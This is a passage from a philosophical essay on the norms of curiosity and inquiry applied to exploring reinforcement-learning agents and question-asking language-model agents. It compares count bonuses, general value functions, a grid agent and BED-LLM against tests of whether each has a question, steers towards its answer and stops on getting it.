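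Mixed cases are common. On her first visit, Ann might have wanted both to know what the painting looked like and to enjoy it. Similarly, an agent's designer might add a count bonus to an information-gain bonus. Once the model has learned A's rule, the information-gain bonus drops to nearly nothing while the count bonus continues. We can then say that the agent's curiosity about A has ended and that something else is keeping it there, without having to say that it was never curious.

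### What the three accounts imply

The desire-to-know account fits this last way of talking best. Once the agent knows A's rule, a desire to come to know it has been fulfilled. If the agent continues, either it wants something else or it has failed to register that it knows. Only that failure could break the norm, and it requires an agent that normally registers what it knows. If the agent is only trying to become surer, it is checking, as Deming was, and is not curious.

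On the question-content account, the norm can apply to more creatures, because a creature can have a question without any idea of its own knowledge. A creature breaks the norm when it has one state whose content is the question and another that contains the answer. Information-gain agents can't easily be in both states, because the same model holds their set of possible answers and records what they have learned. Once the model gives one rule nearly all the probability, the question is no longer open. To break the norm, the agent would need to represent the question separately, where updates to the model don't affect it.

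On the motoric account, curiosity contains anticipated actions and their likely results, but no question. A norm against having an attitude towards a question one has answered therefore doesn't apply to it, in machines or in people. One could apply the norm to the question implicit in a rat's exploring, but the norm would then be part of how we describe the rat, not part of what is going on in it.

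Curiosity can still go wrong on this account. In *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, the signal of ignorance can be correct or incorrect, even in a creature with no concept of knowing. If the signal stays strong after the creature has learned everything there is to learn, it is false. The paper also says that the function of curiosity is to acquire knowledge, as the function of hunger is to take in nutrients. Hunger that persists after a large meal is a malfunction. The paper compares the unpleasantness of resisting an urge to look with that of resisting an urge to scratch. An itch that outlasts the insect bite is a nuisance, but it would be odd to tell someone that she ought not to have it.

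### Rechecking a button that may have changed

An agent whose bonus grows back presses A even though it knows that A gives green, much as Deming tries the handle of a door she knows she locked. But the agent has a better excuse if its world can change. Deming is checking whether she locked the door, which she already knows. The agent knows that A gave green at step 100 and presses it again to see whether it does at step 500. These are different questions, just as the eighth press of B raises a different question from the seventh, so the agent's excuse doesn't depend on whether double-checking is ever proper.

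The excuse depends on how likely a change is. If the button has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rewired at each step, most of us would say we still knew how it worked after ten steps, but not after 400.

The excuse fails because Dyna-Q+ would go back after about 400 steps in either kind of world. Suppose it has gone back ten times over 4,000 steps and A has always been green. If somebody were rewiring the button at the assumed rate, the chance of its staying unchanged for that long would be about 2 percent. A person would conclude that changes are rarer than she had feared and wait longer between visits, but the agent's gaps stay the same. It resembles the people Friedman mentions who double-check incessantly. We object less to any single check than to the fact that none of their checks affects the next.

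An agent may press a button without checking anything. Haziza observes that someone may withdraw cash to be sure of having enough for a trip, which isn't an inquiry. Similarly, if a task requires a green lamp, an agent may press A to make sure that the lamp is green, as someone might turn a key twice to make sure that a door is locked. The ignorance norm doesn't apply to such presses.

### Which questions an AI system should raise

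Recent work on AI and inquiry has added norms about which questions to take up. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI assistants should embody "inquiry complexes", the structured sets of questions that communities of truth-seekers build up over time. Oxford HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex*, which credits the idea to Koralus, describes these as the questions you have to face to hold a serious view about a central question, even one without a settled answer. The lab is exploring whether one can capture such sets so that an AI system can help people think a question through for themselves.

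According to *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026), most existing AI agents that ask questions on their own initiative do so to clear up an uncertainty somebody has already recognised, such as a missing detail. The paper calls for agents that can also raise questions about things neither the user nor the system realises they don't know. Because existing evidence can't justify such a question, it argues that an agent should limit how far it acts on one.

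Both proposals concern systems that talk to people, not agents that explore mazes, but they suggest a defence of pressing button A after ten greens that the ignorance norm doesn't undermine. Anyone with a serious view about A should perhaps have asked whether it changes colour after a hundred presses, or when someone presses B in between. An agent that considers only "fair" and "always green" has no such questions, and a bonus that continues after its model is confident may lead it to a press that shows both are wrong. But a model that can represent only those two rules would attribute a late red to a fair button, so the extra presses wouldn't help it. Also, the evidence gives so little reason to expect such a surprise that a few presses now and then seem enough.

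The norms of human researchers may be changing as well. Daily Nous' *Philosopher-Led Project on AI and Evolving Norms of Inquiry* (2025) describes a project led by Purdue philosopher Eamon Duede, with a $250,000 grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. It will study how AI is altering the standards by which different disciplines produce and justify knowledge. The project concerns what researchers owe one another when machines take part in their inquiries, which is a separate question from what obligations, if any, the machines have.

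### A defect or a lapse

When a clock runs slow, we blame both the clock and its maker, in different senses, but we don't think the clock has failed by its own standards. Many people will think the same of an agent that keeps pressing A. Its designer chose a bonus that depends on visits, and the bonus follows the formula.

The fact that somebody else is responsible for the habit doesn't show this. If a woman's parents trained her to try the door ten times every night, she is still the one who tries it, and we can think she ought to stop by the third time. So the defence needs to identify some difference between her and the agent besides where the habit came from.

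Losing trust doesn't separate people from instruments, since we also trust a faulty fuel gauge less. Carolina Flores and Elise Woodard, as Haziza recounts, argue that norms about gathering evidence are epistemic because people who gather too little lose some of our trust, a distinctively epistemic penalty. Someone who gathers far too much loses a different kind of trust. We would believe her when she says that the door is locked, but not rely on her to decide when to leave the house. An engineer would treat the agent the same way, trusting its model of A but not its choice of where to go next.

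A better difference between a person and a count-based agent is whether they can respond to the fact that they already know the answer. A woman who keeps checking a locked door may see the point if someone tells her she already knows it is locked, even if she finds it hard to act on. A count-based agent cannot take in such a remark, and only a programmer can change its bonus schedule. The stored value is a less clear case, because the agent lowers it by itself as it presses and gets nothing, much as a person stops looking in a cupboard where the biscuits used to be. The agent does correct itself here, but in response to the lack of reward and not to the thought that it already knew.

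"Defect" may be the wrong word for some of these agents as well. The predictor that forgets button A is defective because its designer wanted it to remember. But the Dyna-Q+ bonus is working properly when it sends the agent back to A, since Sutton designed it to revisit neglected actions. Running it in a world that never changes would be the user's mistake, not a defect in the bonus. A designer who wants her agent to explore as widely as possible may be happy with a visit count that doesn't depend on the answers.

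Any of this could be a lapse only if such systems can act for reasons, and philosophers haven't agreed on whether even far more capable systems can. Inquiry's *AI Agents*, a call for papers with a May 2026 deadline, invites work on whether contemporary AI systems, especially large language models, make choices, form intentions or act for reasons. If exploring agents don't act for reasons, an agent that keeps pressing A can be badly built or badly used, but it can't be unreasonable. The ignorance norm would then apply to its designer only if she was still wondering how A works herself.

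## Agents that store a question and stop when it is answered

The part of an agent that chooses actions receives an exploration bonus only as a number, so it is hard to tell what question, if any, the agent has. Some designs store the question explicitly, as a specification of something to predict, a place to reach, or a sentence in English. An agent can store a question without using it, so the three tests still apply to each design. They are whether a state distinguishes possible answers, ends because the agent has got one, and steers the agent towards getting one.

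### Predictions as questions

A value estimate forecasts reward, but the same learning method can forecast any signal an agent can measure. Murphy's example is whether a loud bang has just occurred. In 2011 Richard Sutton and colleagues built a system called Horde around such forecasts, which they called general value functions.

A designer specifies a general value function by choosing a signal, a policy and a discount. *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023) defines the quantity to forecast as

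G = C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …

C₁ is the signal's value after the next step, C₂ its value after the step after that, and so on. The discount γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later signals count for less. The general value function is the average of G for an agent that follows the chosen policy. *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (2021) describes it informally as a question about how much of a signal will accumulate over some period. The agent's answer is a separate set of numbers that it adjusts as it learns.

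For button A, let the signal be 1 when the light is green and 0 otherwise, let the policy be to keep pressing A, and let γ be 0.9. *General Value Function Networks* (2018) explains that a constant discount corresponds to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which here is ten. The question is then roughly "How many times will I see green in the next ten presses if I keep pressing A?" The right answer is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. For button B, it is 5.

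The specification doesn't contain these answers. Suppose the agent's estimate for A starts at 0, and each press moves it a tenth of the way towards the sum of the signal just received and 0.9 times the current estimate. The estimate is 0.1 after one press, 6.3 after a hundred and 9.9 after five hundred, while the question stays the same.

The English wording only approximates the question the agent stores. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a red light will appear within about ten presses of B, and each press has a 50 percent chance of showing red. *General Value Function Networks* handles this sort of case by setting the discount to zero once red appears, so that the signal counts only once. With exactly ten presses, the probability of at least one red is 99.9 percent. But a discount of 0.9 treats every press as having a one in ten chance of being the last, so the answer to the agent's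 question is 91 percent.

Horde runs many of these forecasts at once. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) describes each as belonging to a sub-agent called a demon, with the signals as questions and the learned values as answers. A demon can learn about one way of behaving while the robot follows another, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists among Horde's main features. For example, a robot that alternates between A and B can still learn what would happen if it pressed only A. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) notes that combining policies, sensors and time scales easily yields millions of distinct questions.

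A general value function passes the answer-set test. Its possible answers for button A run from 0 to 10, and if the designer changes the signal from green to red, the same presses lead to a different answer. Buttons with different rules can have the same answer, though. The button that strictly alternates between green and red averages 5, as B does. An agent that remembered the last colour would forecast 5.3 when green was due next and 4.7 when red was, but the difference wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to know roughly how much green to expect.

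It fails the other two tests. In Horde, the questions are specified independently of the policy that controls the robot. A demon with a question about A learns if the robot happens to press A, and it keeps adjusting its estimate for as long as the presses continue. A rain gauge also collects the answer to a question without wanting to know it.

A designer could connect the questions to behaviour by rewarding the agent for improving its answers. Suppose the reward is the size of the change in the estimate. For A, this is 0.1 on the first press, 0.037 after a hundred presses and 0.0007 after five hundred, so the agent gradually loses its reason to press A. For B, the estimate settles near 5 and then moves by about 0.05 on every press, up for green and down for red, so the agent keeps being rewarded for pressing B and the noisy-television problem returns. A better reward would be the net change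 over many presses. In a hundred presses of B the small movements add up to 5, but the estimate typically ends only about 0.3 from where it started. With this reward, the agent would have an explicit question, would try to answer it and would mostly lose interest once it had the answer.

Someone or something still has to choose the questions. *General Value Function Networks* leaves this to experts or simple heuristics. Murphy describes a design in which one neural network, the question network, learns which signals and discounts to use, and another, the answer network, learns the forecasts. The programmer then doesn't have to choose the questions. But the forecasts are meant to help with the agent's main task, for instance as extra input to its policy, so the agent's interest in them is more like that of the woman who needs medicine and wants to know whether the pharmacy is open.

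### Describing what one hasn't met

Ady and colleagues wanted something more like a reader's curiosity about one particular thing. They draw on the philosopher Ilhan Inan, who uses "inostensible concept" for a concept of something a person can describe but hasn't yet met. The reader who sees the dark splash on the wall can think about how the fluid got there without knowing how, because she already understands fluids and walls. When she reads about the clergymen and the soup, the concept becomes ostensible and her curiosity ends.

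On Inan's view, a person with such a concept is curious only if she also takes a certain kind of interest in it. Her curiosity is satisfied only when she has an experience that she believes is enough to tell her what the description refers to. If such an experience is all it takes, a reader who accepted a false story about the wall would be satisfied, whereas Haziza and Whitcomb would say that she only seemed to be.

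Unlike a set of possible answers, a description such as "the person who stole the necklace" gives a condition that the thief must meet without listing any suspects. This fits Friedman's point that someone can wonder about a question without being able to think of any possible answer. Descriptions fit yes-or-no questions less well, since it is hard to see what object someone hasn't encountered when she wonders whether the bank is open.

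Inan denies that animals and children who can't yet speak are curious in this sense, and attributes their exploring to an instinct for novelty. Ady and colleagues think this is hasty, because a creature may have concepts it can't communicate. The dispute matters for machines, since an agent that moves around a grid has no language either.

They propose five properties of this "specific" curiosity. The first is directedness, which means that a curious person acts to find out the thing they don't know. In one experiment they describe, researchers put a trivia question beside a lift with a notice that the answer was in the stairwell, and more people took the stairs. The second, cessation when satisfied, is close to the stopping test. The third is voluntary exposure, which means that people seek out things that will make them curious, such as mystery novels. The fourth, transience, means that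 curiosity ends when something distracts the person. For example, someone may wonder about a magazine headline at the till and forget it on the way home. The fifth, coherent long-term learning, means that people's curiosity favours things that connect with what they already know.

The evidence for these properties is uneven. Ady and colleagues note that few experiments have tested whether getting the answer ends curiosity. In one that did, everyone saw a blurred picture, and the people who then saw a clear version reported less curiosity than those who didn't. In four experiments, most participants declined an offer to be teased with missing information and then given it, which is evidence against voluntary exposure. Ady and colleagues suggest that people learn to seek such exposure through experience with particular kinds of puzzle, and that the laboratory tasks may have been too unfamiliar.

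The idea that curiosity is transient is also hard to reconcile with Friedman's view that a question stays on a person's research agenda while she does other things. If curiosity ends with every distraction, a detective who stops for lunch is no longer curious about the murder, although she is presumably still investigating it.

### A bookshop on a grid

Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with the first three properties. It moves on an 11 by 11 grid, where it can go up, diagonally up or sideways, or stay where it is, but can't go down. If it leaves the top row, it reappears in the middle of the bottom row. The environment provides no reward. The central square represents a bookshop. Whenever the agent enters it, the program randomly picks one of nine squares near the top as the target.

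The agent has a lasting value estimate and a temporary one. While there is a target, the program computes the temporary estimate for every square by subtracting a point for each step between that square and the target, so nearer squares have higher values. The agent moves to the neighbouring square with the highest temporary value, which takes it straight to the target. When it arrives, the program deletes the target and sets the temporary estimate to zero everywhere. The agent then follows its lasting estimate again, with a random move about one time in five.

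A separate rule produces voluntary exposure. On each move, the program subtracts the current square's temporary value when it updates that square's lasting value. Temporary values are negative, so this raises the lasting value of every square the agent crosses while it has a target, and the increase is largest for squares far from the target. Ady and colleagues say they chose this rule more from intuition than theory.

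They ran the agent 30 times for 5,000 steps each. The bookshop, which triggered the agent's searches, ended up with the highest lasting value, and the agent learned a direct path to it from the bottom row. The values of the target squares, where the searches ended, stayed near zero.

They then removed one piece of the program at a time. Without the lines that delete the target, the agent went to its first target and stayed there, making one first visit and 4,996 repeat visits. Without the rule that sends it towards the target, it reached an average of only 1.2 targets per run, and none in nearly half of the runs. When they replaced the penalty for each step with a reward at the target, the agent behaved much as before, so the unpleasantness of not knowing, which some psychologists emphasise, was not essential here.

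The temporary estimate ends cleanly, but by then it has changed the lasting one. In a grid 101 squares wide, where the agent no longer returned to a fixed place at the bottom, it could get stuck among squares it had crossed on its way to an earlier target. In one run it visited the bookshop only twice. The lasting values of the squares where it was stuck fell so slowly that Ady and colleagues didn't expect it to unlearn its preference for them in any reasonable time.

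This agent has nothing to find out at its target, although it appears to pass the stopping test because its interest ends when it gets there. The program tells it where the target is as soon as it enters the bookshop, so even "Where is the target?" is already answered. Suppose we put a lamp on the target square and said that the agent was curious about the lamp's colour. The agent would stop on arrival whether or not it saw the lamp, and it would go there even if we told it the colour in advance. A delivery robot with an address behaves in the same way.

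The agent fails the answer-set test for the same reason, since nothing in it distinguishes one possible discovery from another. It comes closest to passing the guidance test, though it is guided by a location. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) presented the agent as a proof of concept in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, and acknowledged that they did not tackle how an agent could recognise a gap in its information or predict what would fill it. They wrote by hand the module that decides when the agent becomes curious and what will satisfy its curiosity. They also gave the agent a perfect model of the grid, which it used to plan its route.

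### Twenty questions

Agents built on language models have the opposite strengths, because they have plenty of possible answers and can write their questions as sentences. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses expected information gain to choose what a language model should ask. Its main test is the game of 20 Questions. One model, the answerer, receives an item such as an animal or a celebrity, and the questioner has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify it. The questioner knows the kind of item but not the list of possible items.

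On each turn, the program has the model propose at least 15 candidates if it can. It discards any candidate for which the model gives the recorded answer to an earlier question a probability below 20 percent. It treats the remaining candidates as equally likely and has the model suggest 15 possible next questions. For each question, it asks the model how likely each answer would be if the item were, say, Elvis Presley, and does the same for the other candidates. It uses these probabilities to compute how much the answer is expected to reduce its uncertainty about the item, and asks the question with the largest expected reduction.

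Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with made-up figures for a game in which the program already knows that the item is a man born in the twentieth century. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97, of which 0.17 would remain even if the program knew who the person was, so the expected gain is 0.80. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89, but 0.88 of that would remain, so the expected gain is only 0.01. The same subtraction separates button B's rule from the colour of its next light.

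The method was tested with six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things. On average, the models succeeded 37.4 percentage points more often with the method than when they were only told to ask good questions. The table gives the success rates for GPT-4o, each with a standard error of about 3 to 5 points.

| How the program chooses questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
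|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes each question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The question that splits the candidates most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| The model picks from the same list of suggested questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Expected information gain, without checking candidates against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The differences between rows are more useful because they show which parts of the program matter.

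The stored questions affect what the agent does, but mostly because of the checking step. When Choudhury and colleagues removed it, the model could still read the earlier questions and answers, yet GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93 to 25 percent. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the person it was looking for was male, but its list of candidates still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks until the check removed them. So giving a model a sentence to read doesn't guarantee that the sentence will affect what the model considers possible.

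The question of which item the answerer has in mind also affects what the program does, because it determines what counts as a candidate and therefore what counts as information. Choudhury and colleagues show this with their other test, in which the program has to learn someone's taste in films. Asking for the person's favourite ice-cream flavour would produce an unpredictable answer but give no information about their taste in films, so its expected gain is zero. A version of the program that looked only for unpredictable answers did no better in this test than telling the model to ask questions.

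The girl whose uncle gives her sweets learned to surprise him without knowing what he expected, whereas the part of the program that selects a question has the question itself and an estimate of what each answer would show. That part is ordinary code, not the language model. It computes the gain for each question and picks the question with the highest. This division of labour doesn't seem decisive, because if a person worked out the best question with pencil and paper, we would still say that she had the question. It may matter to some extent, since the table shows that GPT-4o did worse when it picked from the list itself.

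The formula alone doesn't make the program stop when it has the answer. When only one candidate is left, every further question has an expected gain of zero, because the program predicts answers from that candidate alone. Choudhury and colleagues therefore added a rule that the program should ask "Is it X?" when X is the only candidate left. The game ends if the guess is right; otherwise the program adds the answer to its record and continues, up to its limit of 20 questions.

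Suppose an onlooker gives the answer away, and someone records the question "Is it a zebra?" with the answer "yes". The check would discard every other animal, and the rule would then make the program ask "Is it a zebra?" This need not breach the ignorance norm, even though the answer is already in the record, because players of this game also use a guess to announce the answer, just as a pupil who writes "15" in an exam isn't asking what x is. Guessing with one candidate left is also sensible in ordinary play, because the program has considered only a small sample of all animals.

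In the film test, the program made better recommendations than the simpler methods, but it always asked exactly five multiple-choice questions. If the first two answers had revealed everything about the person's taste, it would still have asked three more. It therefore fails the stopping test here, although it uses the same formula as in the game.

### What each design leaves to its programmer

| Design | Distinguishes answers | Stops because it has the answer | Steers towards the answer | Left to the programmer |
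|---|---|---|---|---|
| General value function | Yes | No | No | The question, unless a network learns it |
| General value function with a reward for net improvement | Yes | Mostly, by fading | Yes | The question and the reward |
| Ady and colleagues' grid agent | No | No, it stops on arrival | Only towards a place | When to become curious, the target and the map |
| BED-LLM in 20 Questions | Yes | Partly, through the guessing rule | Yes | The main question, the guessing rule and the limit of 20 |
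| BED-LLM with films | Yes | No, it stops after five questions | Yes | The main question and the limit of five |

A stopping rule should be judged by whether it refers to the answer, as the guessing rule does, or to something else, such as a place or a number of turns. The fact that a programmer wrote the rule is not by itself a reason to doubt it, since animals didn't choose what ends their curiosity either.

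Suppose an agent in the two-button box starts with two equally likely possibilities for button A, fair and always green. A temporary value estimate makes pressing A attractive, and the program deletes that estimate once either probability passes 99 percent. If A always gives green, the agent stops after seven presses, because by then the chance that the button is fair is 1 in 129. If it watched a recording of seven green lights instead, the program would delete the estimate before the agent pressed A. This agent would pass all three tests, but it would sometimes stop with a false belief, since a fair button has a 1 in 128 chance of giving seven greens in a row.

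The programmer still chose the 99 percent threshold. At 99.9 percent the agent would need ten greens, and people disagree about which threshold better matches knowing in their own case. The larger gap is that the agent can't raise a question. BED-LLM comes up with its own smaller questions, but only to help answer one its designers set. The question network Murphy describes goes further, since it learns which signals to ask about. The agent at the box can do neither, so if somebody added a bell to the box, the agent would have no question about the bell until a programmer gave it one.
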